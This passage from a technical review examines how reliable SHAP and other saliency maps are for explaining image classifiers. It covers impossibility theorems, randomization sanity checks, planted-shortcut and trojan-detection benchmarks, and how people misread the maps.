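So far the changes have consisted of hiding whole regions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask about smaller changes, such as making one pixel slightly brighter and leaving the rest of the picture alone. They prove that, without further knowledge of the model, SHAP values cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing. The proof covers every attribution method with two properties:

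- Completeness (Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy): the attributions add up to the score for the input minus the average score over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model merely adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild conditions, and so does the usual form of SHAP, which fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the form of SHAP that uses the visible features to fill in the hidden ones, but do not prove it.

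The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the pixel can vary around its present value, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models includes models that, within that range, behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart and, outside it, follow straight lines. Neural networks of reasonable size can meet the second assumption, because the common ReLU type computes piecewise linear functions.

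Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the score stays flat or rises as a pixel gets brighter. "Flat" is the null hypothesis. The test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting "flat". Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps "flat", taken for the flat model on which it does worst. Sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects "flat", taken for the rising model on which it does worst. The theorem states that

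specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.5, already reaches this limit. If a rule detects every rising model with a probability of at least 0.9, its guaranteed probability of recognising a flat one is no more than 0.1. The bound also means that the likelihood ratio a user can guarantee in advance, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, cannot exceed 1.

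The proof uses a model that adds up separate functions of single pixels. For such a model, completeness and linearity require each pixel's attribution to equal its contribution at its present brightness minus its average contribution over the baseline. The attribution therefore depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the brightness the user cares about.

Two models can give a pixel the same attribution even though brightening it raises one model's score and lowers the other's. Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the baseline is 0.2, and the user cares about brightnesses from 0.4 to 0.6. In that range, one model's score equals the brightness x and the other's equals 1 − x, so both currently score 0.5. Below 0.4, each model's score can follow a straight line to any value at the baseline. If both score 0.5 there, both attributions are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If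 both score 0.1, both attributions are 0.4. A rule that predicts the effect of brightening from the attribution alone must treat the two models alike, so its chance of being right about one equals its chance of being wrong about the other.

According to the theorem, for any two behaviours that a user wants to distinguish, there are infinitely many pairs of models that differ in exactly that respect but share an attribution. A rule that relies on the attribution cannot tell the models in such a pair apart. This result is stronger than showing that some models share an attribution, which is unsurprising for a summary.

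The theorem does not apply to every attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can reliably show whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature, because the gradient depends only on how the model behaves at the input. SHAP values instead account for the difference between the model's score at the input and its score at the baseline.

### How a sign can mislead

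To see how this affects the colours on a map, suppose a model has one input x, such as a pixel's brightness on a scale centred on zero, and its score is f(x) = x² − x. The current value is x = 1, and the baseline is 0.775 or −0.775 with equal probability.

| Input | Score f(x) |
|---|---|
| Present value, 1 | 0 |
| Baseline value, 0.775 | −0.17 |
| Baseline value, −0.775 | 1.38 |
| Average over the baseline | 0.60 |

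The attribution is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, so the map would show the pixel in blue. The slope of the score is 2x − 1, which is +1 at x = 1, so making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the score. Blue correctly indicates that the present score is below the baseline average, but a reader would be wrong to infer that brightening the pixel would lower the score.

The sign of an attribution can also change while the model stays the same. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), part of a model's score is −x², and the current value is x = 4, where the slope is −8. The attribution is −16 + 13 = −3 if the baseline values are spread evenly from 2 to 5, but −16 + 28 = +12 if they are spread evenly from 2 to 8.

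Bilodeau and colleagues show that such errors need not be rare. They consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models, and for about 30% when n = 2 and the baseline is ±0.775.

The proof of the average-case result works only if the baseline averages zero, as ±0.775 does, but the published statement leaves out this condition. If the baseline were always +0.775, the stated conditions would still hold, but the signs would disagree for only about 2% of the models. The result therefore shows that a simple family of models can produce many wrong signs, but not that wrong signs are common for every baseline.

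### Experiments with trained networks

Training might produce networks for which SHAP values are more informative than the theorem guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, five of tabular measurements and three of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random starting points and took 20 test examples. On the images, they sampled 10 pixels for each test because checking every pixel would have taken too long.

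To find out how a network responded to a pixel, they made 20 copies of the image, varying the pixel by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The first task was to say whether brightening the pixel raised the score more than darkening it did. The second was to say whether the network was sensitive to the pixel, defined as a variation in score above the 80th percentile for comparison examples. The rule used the signed attribution for the direction task and the attribution's size for the sensitivity task. They tried 40 thresholds for each task.

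SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random on the images.

The image result is weaker evidence against SHAP maps than it looks. The plain gradient should do well when the change is small, so its failure on images suggests that the task was very hard. Changing one pixel by at most 10% hardly affects most image networks, and with still smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output unchanged. The version of SHAP used for images also hides groups of pixels, so a single pixel's SHAP value partly reflects its neighbours. The experiment does show that nobody should use a SHAP map to predict the effect of slightly changing one pixel, but it did not test whether a red ear means that the network responds to the ear.

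*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and other attribution methods to features inside a language model, not an image model, and compared the attributions with the effects of larger interventions on those features. In one part of the model, the methods agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but corresponded poorly with the effects of the interventions. These results come from a single model, layer and task. They still count against the common habit of trusting a reading because two attribution methods give similar pictures, since methods that share assumptions can share errors.

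### Worst cases and whole regions

The theorem describes a worst case. It defines specificity and sensitivity by the models on which a rule does worst, and those models were not trained for tasks such as recognising dogs. A rule could fail on contrived models and still work on most real ones, so the theorem does not prove that SHAP maps are no better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues claim only that users cannot conclude they are doing better than guessing unless they know something more about the model or the data. A reader who relies on the maps therefore has to show that they work on networks of the kind in question. Neither the polynomial models nor the single-pixel tests show whether they do for regions of photographs.

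A stronger objection is that people read regions, not pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features. The extended version assumes a class of models with up to 2ᵏ straight pieces for a group of k pixels, but the proof uses only sums of simple one-pixel functions, which a network of moderate size could compute even for a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The main limitation is that the extension covers only behaviour in which each pixel in the group has its own separate effect and the effects add up. A pattern such as an ear doesn't meet this condition, because any one of its pixels matters only in combination with the others.

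Readers of SHAP maps also tend to want to know what would happen if the ear were missing, not if it were slightly brighter. The theorem as proved needs a feature that varies continuously, so it does not cover a region that can only be visible or hidden. For such regions, the "either" and "both" models are the more relevant warning, and they use only ordinary functions.

If a region's exact SHAP value is 0.5, revealing that region raises the score by at least 0.5 in at least one combination of visible and hidden regions, because the value is an average and an average cannot exceed its largest term. A strong colour therefore proves that the network responds to the region in some combination, but that combination may not resemble the original photograph.

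### Replies and later results

A later revision of *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) unsurprising, arguing that a linear summary obviously cannot capture a highly non-linear model. This understates the result, because the proof needs only models with a few bends. *Sum-of-Parts* adds its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups instead of single features. That suits images, where neighbouring pixels usually belong together, but someone still has to find the right groups.

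Günther and colleagues ask what a user learns from an explanation. They start with all the functions the user considers possible that match the model's output for a given input, then keep only those that also match the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels than the original set. By this standard, SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees, given a large enough sample, and uninformative about trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep tree can satisfy those constraints and still give any outputs on a finite sample of other inputs.

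By their own definition, an explanation can rule out some functions and still count as uninformative, so they go too far in concluding that current explanations of complex models are meaningless unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. Their work is also limited to tabular data, and they leave image classification to future research. An image network is neither a shallow tree nor an arbitrary function, and it is not known which of the two results describes it better.

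*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and keeps only linearity. A method without completeness falls outside the theorem, though this alone does not make it reliable. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, consider SHAP a prime example of a provable lack of rigour and favour symbolic methods. Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is true of methods in the abstract, but a reader's prediction that hiding the ear will lower the score is right or wrong whichever axioms one prefers.

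*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not rely on these methods until someone has defined exactly what they measure. The essay accepts the criticisms mainly as guidance for research. The theorem is compatible with this position, since a method without a guarantee can still be useful. How useful it is depends on how often its readings are right. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves advise defining the question precisely and querying the model repeatedly.

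### Blank regions

Even when SHAP values are exact, the least reliable claim to draw from a map is that a region has no effect. Suppose a model scores 1 when exactly one of the ear and the collar is visible, and 0 otherwise. The ear adds 1 if it is revealed before the collar and subtracts 1 if it is revealed after, so its SHAP value averages to 0, and so does the collar's. The map is blank, although revealing either region always changes the score by 1. Effects in a real network are unlikely to cancel exactly, but partial cancellation would make a region look paler than its effects warrant.

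People do draw conclusions from Shapley values near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred that eligibility criteria with such values had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

Looking at more inputs does not solve the problem by itself, because a feature can have a SHAP value of zero on every real input and still affect the model's output. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with two features whose data all lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point of the ring, yet the model's output there depends on it. SHAP combines feature values from different data points, and many of the combinations fall outside the ring. In the SHAP calculation, the model's outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's effect on the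 real data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a model does not depend on a feature if that feature's SHAP values are zero for every combination of values that the features can take separately. For small average values, they prove a corresponding limit on how much removing the feature can matter, and this also holds for Kernel SHAP. To apply these results, the user shuffles each column of the data table independently before computing the SHAP values.

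The remedy works less well for photographs. If each pixel is a column, shuffling combines pixels from different images into pictures that look like noise. Small SHAP values for a pixel on these pictures would support the claim that the network doesn't use it, but large values might reflect only how the network reacts to noise. If each column is a grid square instead, the pictures would be patchworks of different images, and the same doubt would apply to a lesser degree.

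Hiding a region directly also does not settle whether the network ignores it. In the "either" model, hiding the ear leaves the score at 1, so a tester might conclude that the network ignores ears. The ear's influence appears only if the tester hides the collar as well, and in a real photograph nobody knows in advance which other regions to hide. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* makes the same point about language models, where deleting one feature seems to spread its activity thinly over many others.

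## Tests of maps on networks whose behaviour is known

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary trained network relies on, so a reading of its map can't be checked against a known answer. High accuracy on new pictures does not show what the network relies on either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test pictures often contain the same misleading cues as the training pictures, so a network that depends on such a cue still scores well.

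Experimenters can test maps by making networks whose behaviour they know. They can destroy what a network has learned to see whether a map depends on that learning at all. They can also plant a shortcut in the training images to see whether a map reveals it and whether a person reading the map notices it.

### Destroying what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two randomization tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back toward the input until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers, leaving the others unchanged, and got similar results.

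The label test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network classifies new images no better than chance. If its map of a "0" looks like the map from a properly trained network, the map cannot explain how a network recognises a 0.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's, did the same. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

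Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient gave mixed results. On maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues gave several blocks of layers random weights. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions also stayed similar. But when the ranking included the attributions' signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, even though the maps still looked like explanations of a bird.

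Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network. Its output closely resembled some of the maps and often marked parts of the object that seemed relevant to the class. They warn that taking such edges for an explanation risks confirmation bias. For example, an edge detector would outline a dog's ear in any photograph. A reader who wrote "uses the ear" on seeing that outline would write it equally often for networks that use the ear and networks that don't, so the note would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

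### Why the outline survives on SHAP maps

The 2018 tests did not include SHAP, but the cause of the surviving outline also applies to it. Many methods multiply something that depends on the network by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. In the linear network described earlier, a pixel with brightness x, weight w and baseline b has a SHAP value of w(x − b). If the image is a white stroke on a black background and the baseline is black, every background pixel has a value of zero whether the weights are trained or random, so both maps can show only the stroke.

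| | Stroke pixel (x = 1) | Background pixel (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weight | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| SHAP value with the trained weight | 0.8 | 0 |
| Random weight | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| SHAP value with the random weight | −0.3 | 0 |

The two networks' weights are unrelated, but both SHAP maps are coloured on the stroke and blank around it. A reader can identify the random network only by the change from red to blue.

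As noted earlier, a black baseline leaves the background of MNIST digits blank in the maps of every network, trained or random. A blur baseline has a similar effect on photographs. Blurring a patch of clear sky barely changes it, so the sky gets almost no credit, while textured areas and edges can get a lot.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much the multiplication matters for Integrated Gradients. They randomized an Inception network layer by layer and compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. Removing the multiplier roughly halved the similarity. The maps without the multiplier looked random from the third layer onwards, but those with it still showed the contents of the photograph.

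Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed maps with DeepLift SHAP and Gradient SHAP, which correspond to the SHAP library's Deep and Gradient explainers, but they left out the multiplier. Both kinds of map responded to the random weights. This does not show that SHAP passes the test, because the values are not SHAP values in the usual sense. Without the multiplier, they no longer add up to the difference between the scores for the picture and the baseline. The researchers state that ordinary Gradient SHAP shares the weakness of Integrated Gradients, but they measured the multiplier's effect only for Integrated Gradients.

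They advise comparing maps with and without the multiplier. This is possible with the Deep and Gradient explainers, but not with the Partition and Kernel explainers, which work directly from differences in score and have no separate multiplier to remove.

Two features of SHAP maps give some protection against mistaking a randomized network's map for a trained one's. The usual red and blue show the sign of each value, which random weights scrambled in the 2018 tests, though taking absolute values removes it. The size of SHAP values is also meaningful. If a randomized network gives nearly the same score to the full picture and the hidden one, its SHAP values must sum to nearly zero, and its map may look almost blank on the trained network's colour scale. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the same range, which removes this difference. The SHAP library does much the same when a user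 draws the two maps as separate figures.

### What passing or failing shows

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the randomization check as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. It is far from sufficient. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random picture would explain nothing, but it would pass because it would produce a completely different picture for every network.

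Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise does well for a mathematical reason. For matching patches of two maps, SSIM includes the product

(2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values in the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ the covariance between them, and c and d constants. If one map is random noise, its covariance with the other is zero on average. The second fraction then shrinks to d / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d), which is small when the variances are large compared with d. The test rewards a low similarity, so a noisy method gets a good result whether or not it reflects the network.

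SHAP maps of single pixels can be noisy, and a noisy map could easily pass a randomization test and still be of little use to a reader. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) describes SHAP's maps of ImageNet photographs as rather noisy. In the paper's insertion test, where higher is better, SHAP scored 28 and a random ranking of the pixels scored 32. SHAP's score was poor partly because its black baseline did not match the random values used in the test. SHAP had the best result of the nine methods in the deletion test, but Hsieh and colleagues suspect that it had found pixels that are easy to disrupt and have no clear meaning.

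Failing the test is also weaker evidence against a map if only the upper layers are random. Binder and colleagues randomized only the layers above the twelfth in VGG-16, an image network. The outlines of a fish, a face and a hat stayed visible on the maps, and a lake and some grass stayed blank. They argue that a faithful map should look like this. If the unchanged lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, so a faithful map leaves that pixel blank both before and after randomization. Shapley values have this property by definition.

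In ResNet-34, connections that skip past a layer carry much of the signal around it, so the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomized a layer. A network that has changed so little should have a similar map. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly in randomization tests, did better than plain gradients when they blurred parts of the picture and recorded the change in the score.

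Randomizing every layer avoids most of this problem, but a map that shows edges may still accurately reflect how the untrained network responds. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of random filters and found that its gradient maps show edges, because different units are active at an edge than on a plain surface.

The dispute is about whether a method deserves blame for failing. A reader's problem is simpler. If the ear is equally prominent on the map of a network that has learned nothing, the ear on the trained network's map is no evidence that the network learned to use ears, however faithful both maps are. (Annotators can include such maps as controls in their own work.)

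### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the user does not already suspect. They worked with hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each task they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class:

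- a small hospital tag with the letters "MGH";
- a pattern of vertical stripes;
- a blur applied to the background.

In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image from the "pre-puberty" class. The tag has no medical connection with age, but a network can use it to classify those images correctly.

To check that a network really had learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score. Take images that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to the signal's class. Add the signal to each one. The score is the fraction that the network now moves into that class:

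spurious score = P( prediction with the signal added is class j | prediction without it is not class j )

If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and pasting the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The experiment did not cover networks in between, which use a shortcut only some of the time.

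The study tested four kinds of attribution map: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. It did not test SHAP. Each measure compares two pictures by SSIM. The study treats values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

- The known-signal measure takes the spurious network's map of an image that contains the signal and compares it with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
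- The unknown-signal measure, which the study calls "cause for concern", compares the spurious and normal networks' maps of an ordinary image without the signal. A high value is bad, because somebody who saw only such images would have no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image that contains the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal network looks as suspicious as the spurious one. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the signal.

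The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: normal network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

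When the spurious network was given a tagged image, the maps marked the tag. Guided Backpropagation marked it best, even though it failed the randomization tests. The study reports similar findings for the stripes.

The normal network's maps marked the tag nearly as well, although that network did not use it. With plain gradients, the match with the ideal map was 0.65 for the spurious network and 0.56 for the normal one. The gap was often smaller in the other tasks. It was 0.01 with SmoothGrad on the knee X-rays, and with plain gradients on the dogs the normal network scored higher than the spurious one, 0.76 to 0.71. The gap is more informative than the scores themselves, because two maps can match simply because both are mostly blank. When the gap is small, colour on the tag is weak evidence that a network uses it.

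The figures for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Apart from Guided Backpropagation, the methods had similarity values between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag across the three tasks, which is weak similarity or just above it on the study's own scale. The maps of the two networks therefore differed noticeably even on ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. The values alone do not establish this, but it is plausible for other reasons. Two normal networks trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and somebody inspecting a faulty network rarely has a sound copy to compare it with. Even if they noticed a difference, the maps could not highlight the tag, because ordinary images do not contain it.

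Every method failed on the background blur. Even on blurred images, the match with the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. The study's appendix gives much higher figures, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures, so the blur result is less secure than the result for the tag.

### What would carry over to SHAP

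The false alarms might be rarer with SHAP. If the tag has its own region and the network does not respond to it in any combination of regions, the tag's exact SHAP value is zero. Gradient maps do not have this guarantee for a whole region. But a spurious score below 0.1 means only that the tag seldom moves an image into one particular class. The tag could still raise or lower the network's scores, and a SHAP map would then correctly show colour there. Estimation error and regions that combine the tag with part of the hand could add more colour. The 2022 study therefore gives a reason to measure SHAP's false alarms but no estimate of them.

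A shortcut based on blur could be even harder to detect if the explainer also uses blur to hide parts of the image. Suppose a network has learned to associate a blurred background with "pre-puberty", and a user runs the Partition explainer with blur as the baseline. Hiding an already blurred background leaves it blurred, so the shortcut gets almost no credit. Hiding a sharp background blurs it, which raises the "pre-puberty" score, so the map shows the background in blue for that class. A reader would probably think that something in the background is evidence against the class, and would be unlikely to guess that the network responds to blur.

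### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classified dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The experimenters told only a randomly chosen group that the network might rely on spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

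Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the only attribution maps in the study. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and those in the control condition saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
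|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A useful explanation should lower the ratings of spurious networks. Only participants who saw TCAV scores and knew about the possible signals gave them a median rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV had an advantage because it tests for concepts that someone has already named, so the tag can appear as a labelled bar on the chart.

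On a five-point scale, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave spurious networks a median rating of 3 and normal ones a median of 4. Those who saw only predictions and received no warning gave both kinds a median of 4. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, so the study's description of them as ineffective understates their effect. But a 3 is not a rejection, and warning participants about possible shortcuts did not lower it further. Medians on a five-point scale also hide much of the variation in ratings. The control group that received the warning rated the spurious networks higher than the normal ones, which suggests that a one-point difference is weak evidence.

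These results are for SmoothGrad, whose maps show unsigned values that do not add up to a score. Participants might do better or worse with SHAP's coloured regions. Other studies of readers are relevant to that question.

### Shortcuts that are missing, partial or spread out

*Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), by Google's research group PAIR, explores cases that the cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.1 leave out. PAIR trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a watermark to some or all of the cat pictures, then counted how many of the strongest 0.5% of gradient values fell inside the watermark's rectangle.

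When every cat in the training set had a watermark, most of the strongest pixels fell in the watermarked corner, and the maps helped to explain the network's mistakes. When only half the cats had one, the network classified many cats without a watermark as dogs, but very few of their maps highlighted the empty corner. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are poor at showing what is missing. It also notes that some of those cats may have looked like dogs to a poorly trained network, in which case the blank corner in their maps was correct.

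Whether a SHAP map can show that a watermark is missing depends on the baseline. Suppose a network's "cat" score is 1 with a watermark in the corner and 0 without. If a picture's corner is empty, a blur baseline leaves it empty, so the score doesn't change and the corner's SHAP value is 0. If the baseline instead replaces the corner with corners from other pictures, half of which have watermarks, the average score rises to 0.5. The corner's SHAP value is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the map colours it blue. To see this, the user would have to choose a baseline that contains the shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is.

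Another of PAIR's networks told the animals apart by their colour. Its maps highlighted the face and body, which most people expect a sound network to use. A reader would be right to conclude that the network used those regions, since the colour was on the animal, but would probably also conclude, wrongly, that it recognised the animal by its face. Nothing in the map would reveal the mistake. A SHAP map would have the same weakness, because the face and its colour occupy the same region.

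### Trojaned networks

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) included SHAP methods in a benchmark. They implanted trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They did this by changing a small share of the training images and retraining the network for two passes through the data. For example, they added a 64 by 64 pixel patch at a random position to one in every 3,000 images and changed the label. After retraining, a smiley-face patch on any photograph made the network classify the image as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

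The full benchmark has 12 trojans, including some that respond to a style, such as the look of jaguar fur, or to a real object, such as a fork. Casper and colleagues tested attribution maps only on the patches, which have a known location. They applied 16 methods from the Captum software library to 100 images with patches, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 network. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask of the patch, and used an edge detector as the comparison.

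Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the score, beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods beat it modestly on average: plain gradients, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley Value Sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders. Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP were not among them. This is a poor result, since the edge detector uses no information about the network and the trigger was plainly visible.

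The scoring was strict, however. The patch covers about 8% of a 224 by 224 image, and a map that coloured only a quarter of the patch would correlate with the mask at just 0.48, although any reader would notice the patch. The benchmark also used off-the-shelf settings, and Kernel SHAP's results in particular depend on the choice of regions and the number of samples. With a few dozen sensible segments and thousands of samples, it might do much better than it did in the benchmark.

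The task also suits occlusion because the trigger alone determines the answer, so covering it changes the score. In the earlier "either" model, occlusion would show nothing, while SHAP would credit both regions. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with small features, large features and sets of features. They also caution that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

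### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applied the planted-shortcut design to a different kind of explanation, its own method for mapping the parts of training images that influenced a prediction. It planted a patch in the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and varied how common the patch was. As the patch became more common, a growing share of the strongest 10% of pixels in the maps fell inside it. Varying the strength of the shortcut is a better test than comparing two extremes, because a good map should change in step with the network's reliance on the shortcut.

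*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often the shortcut is present, from 0% to 100% of cases, and examines attributions to named concepts. Attributions to real concepts should shrink as a network comes to rely on the shortcut, but with one method, PCBM, they grew on a set of celebrity faces. Their size had a correlation of −0.84 with the network's accuracy on clean images. They were largest when the shortcut was present in every case and the network could no longer classify clean images properly. PCBM explains a network by fitting a simpler model to it, and the simpler model produced arbitrarily large weights. Kernel SHAP also fits a simpler model, but to the scores for a single image, so the finding does not apply to it directly.

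*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises the usual practice of inspecting maps one image at a time and assuming that people can see the shortcut. Its method, OSCAR, divides each image into regions, ranks them by attribution and combines the rankings over the whole dataset. It then compares the rankings for the network under test, a network trained on balanced data, and a network trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. Regions that rank high for the tested network and the attribute predictor, but lower for the balanced network, are possible shortcuts. OSCAR works with any attribution method, so a user could supply SHAP values. The 2023 trojan benchmark remains the most direct test of SHAP among these experiments.

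### Feature claims and absence claims

The tests with planted shortcuts weaken the earlier argument that an unexpected reading, such as that a network relies on the metal tag on an X-ray, is probably stronger evidence than an expected one. The 2022 maps also coloured the planted tag for normal networks, so a reader could report the colour accurately and still be wrong to conclude that the network relied on the tag.

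Suppose maps colour a tag for 90 of 100 networks that use it and for 60 of 100 that do not. The likelihood ratio of the colour is then 1.5. If 5% of networks use the tag, seeing the colour raises the probability that a network uses it to only 7%. The colour is a good reason to test the network with the tag removed or added, but it does not establish a feature claim. Anyone who suspects the tag can measure the spurious score without a map, by pasting the tag on other images and counting how often the answer changes.

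With the same invented numbers, a blank tag is the more informative observation. The tag is blank in the maps for 10 of the 100 networks that use it and 40 of the 100 that don't. This ratio of 0.25 lowers the probability that a network uses the tag from 5% to about 1.3%. A map can therefore give some support to the claim that a network doesn't use a particular visible object, provided the object is present in the images and the map is for the class it might favour. Adebayo and colleagues give similar conditions for confirming a suspected signal with attribution maps. A SHAP map also needs a baseline that really removes the object.

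Clean-looking maps give almost no support to the wider claim that the network uses no shortcuts. A network that relies on background blur or fur colour can produce the same sensible-looking maps as a sound one, and so can a network that relies on a tag if none of the inspected images has one. In those cases the ratio is close to 1, and looking at more maps of the same kind does not improve it.

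## How people misread maps, and where confirmation bias enters

Experiments with planted shortcuts mostly test the maps, but a conclusion about a network also depends on the person reading them. The reader sees the colours, names what lies under them, judges whether the result makes sense and decides when to stop looking, and can go wrong at each step. Three kinds of mistake are easy to confuse because they can all lead to the same wrong conclusion.

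| Mistake | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The ear looks redder than the collar, although both have the same shade | Judgements of the colours change with something else, such as the size of the region |
| Trust in the model | A reader assumes that the network is right and accepts whatever its map highlights | People accept wrong predictions about as often as right ones |
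| Confirmation bias | A reader who expects the network to use ears notes the red ear and overlooks the red collar | The same map leads to different notes from people with different expectations |

The remedies also differ, since a clearer colour scale helps against misperception but does little for a reader who is looking for ears. Published studies sometimes call a result "confirmation bias" when one of the other two descriptions fits it better.

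### Seeing the colours

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people perceive attribution maps comes from text, where a map shades each word by its importance. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged the review's sentiment. The shades were random. The ratings should have depended only on the colours, so any other influence on them came from the readers.

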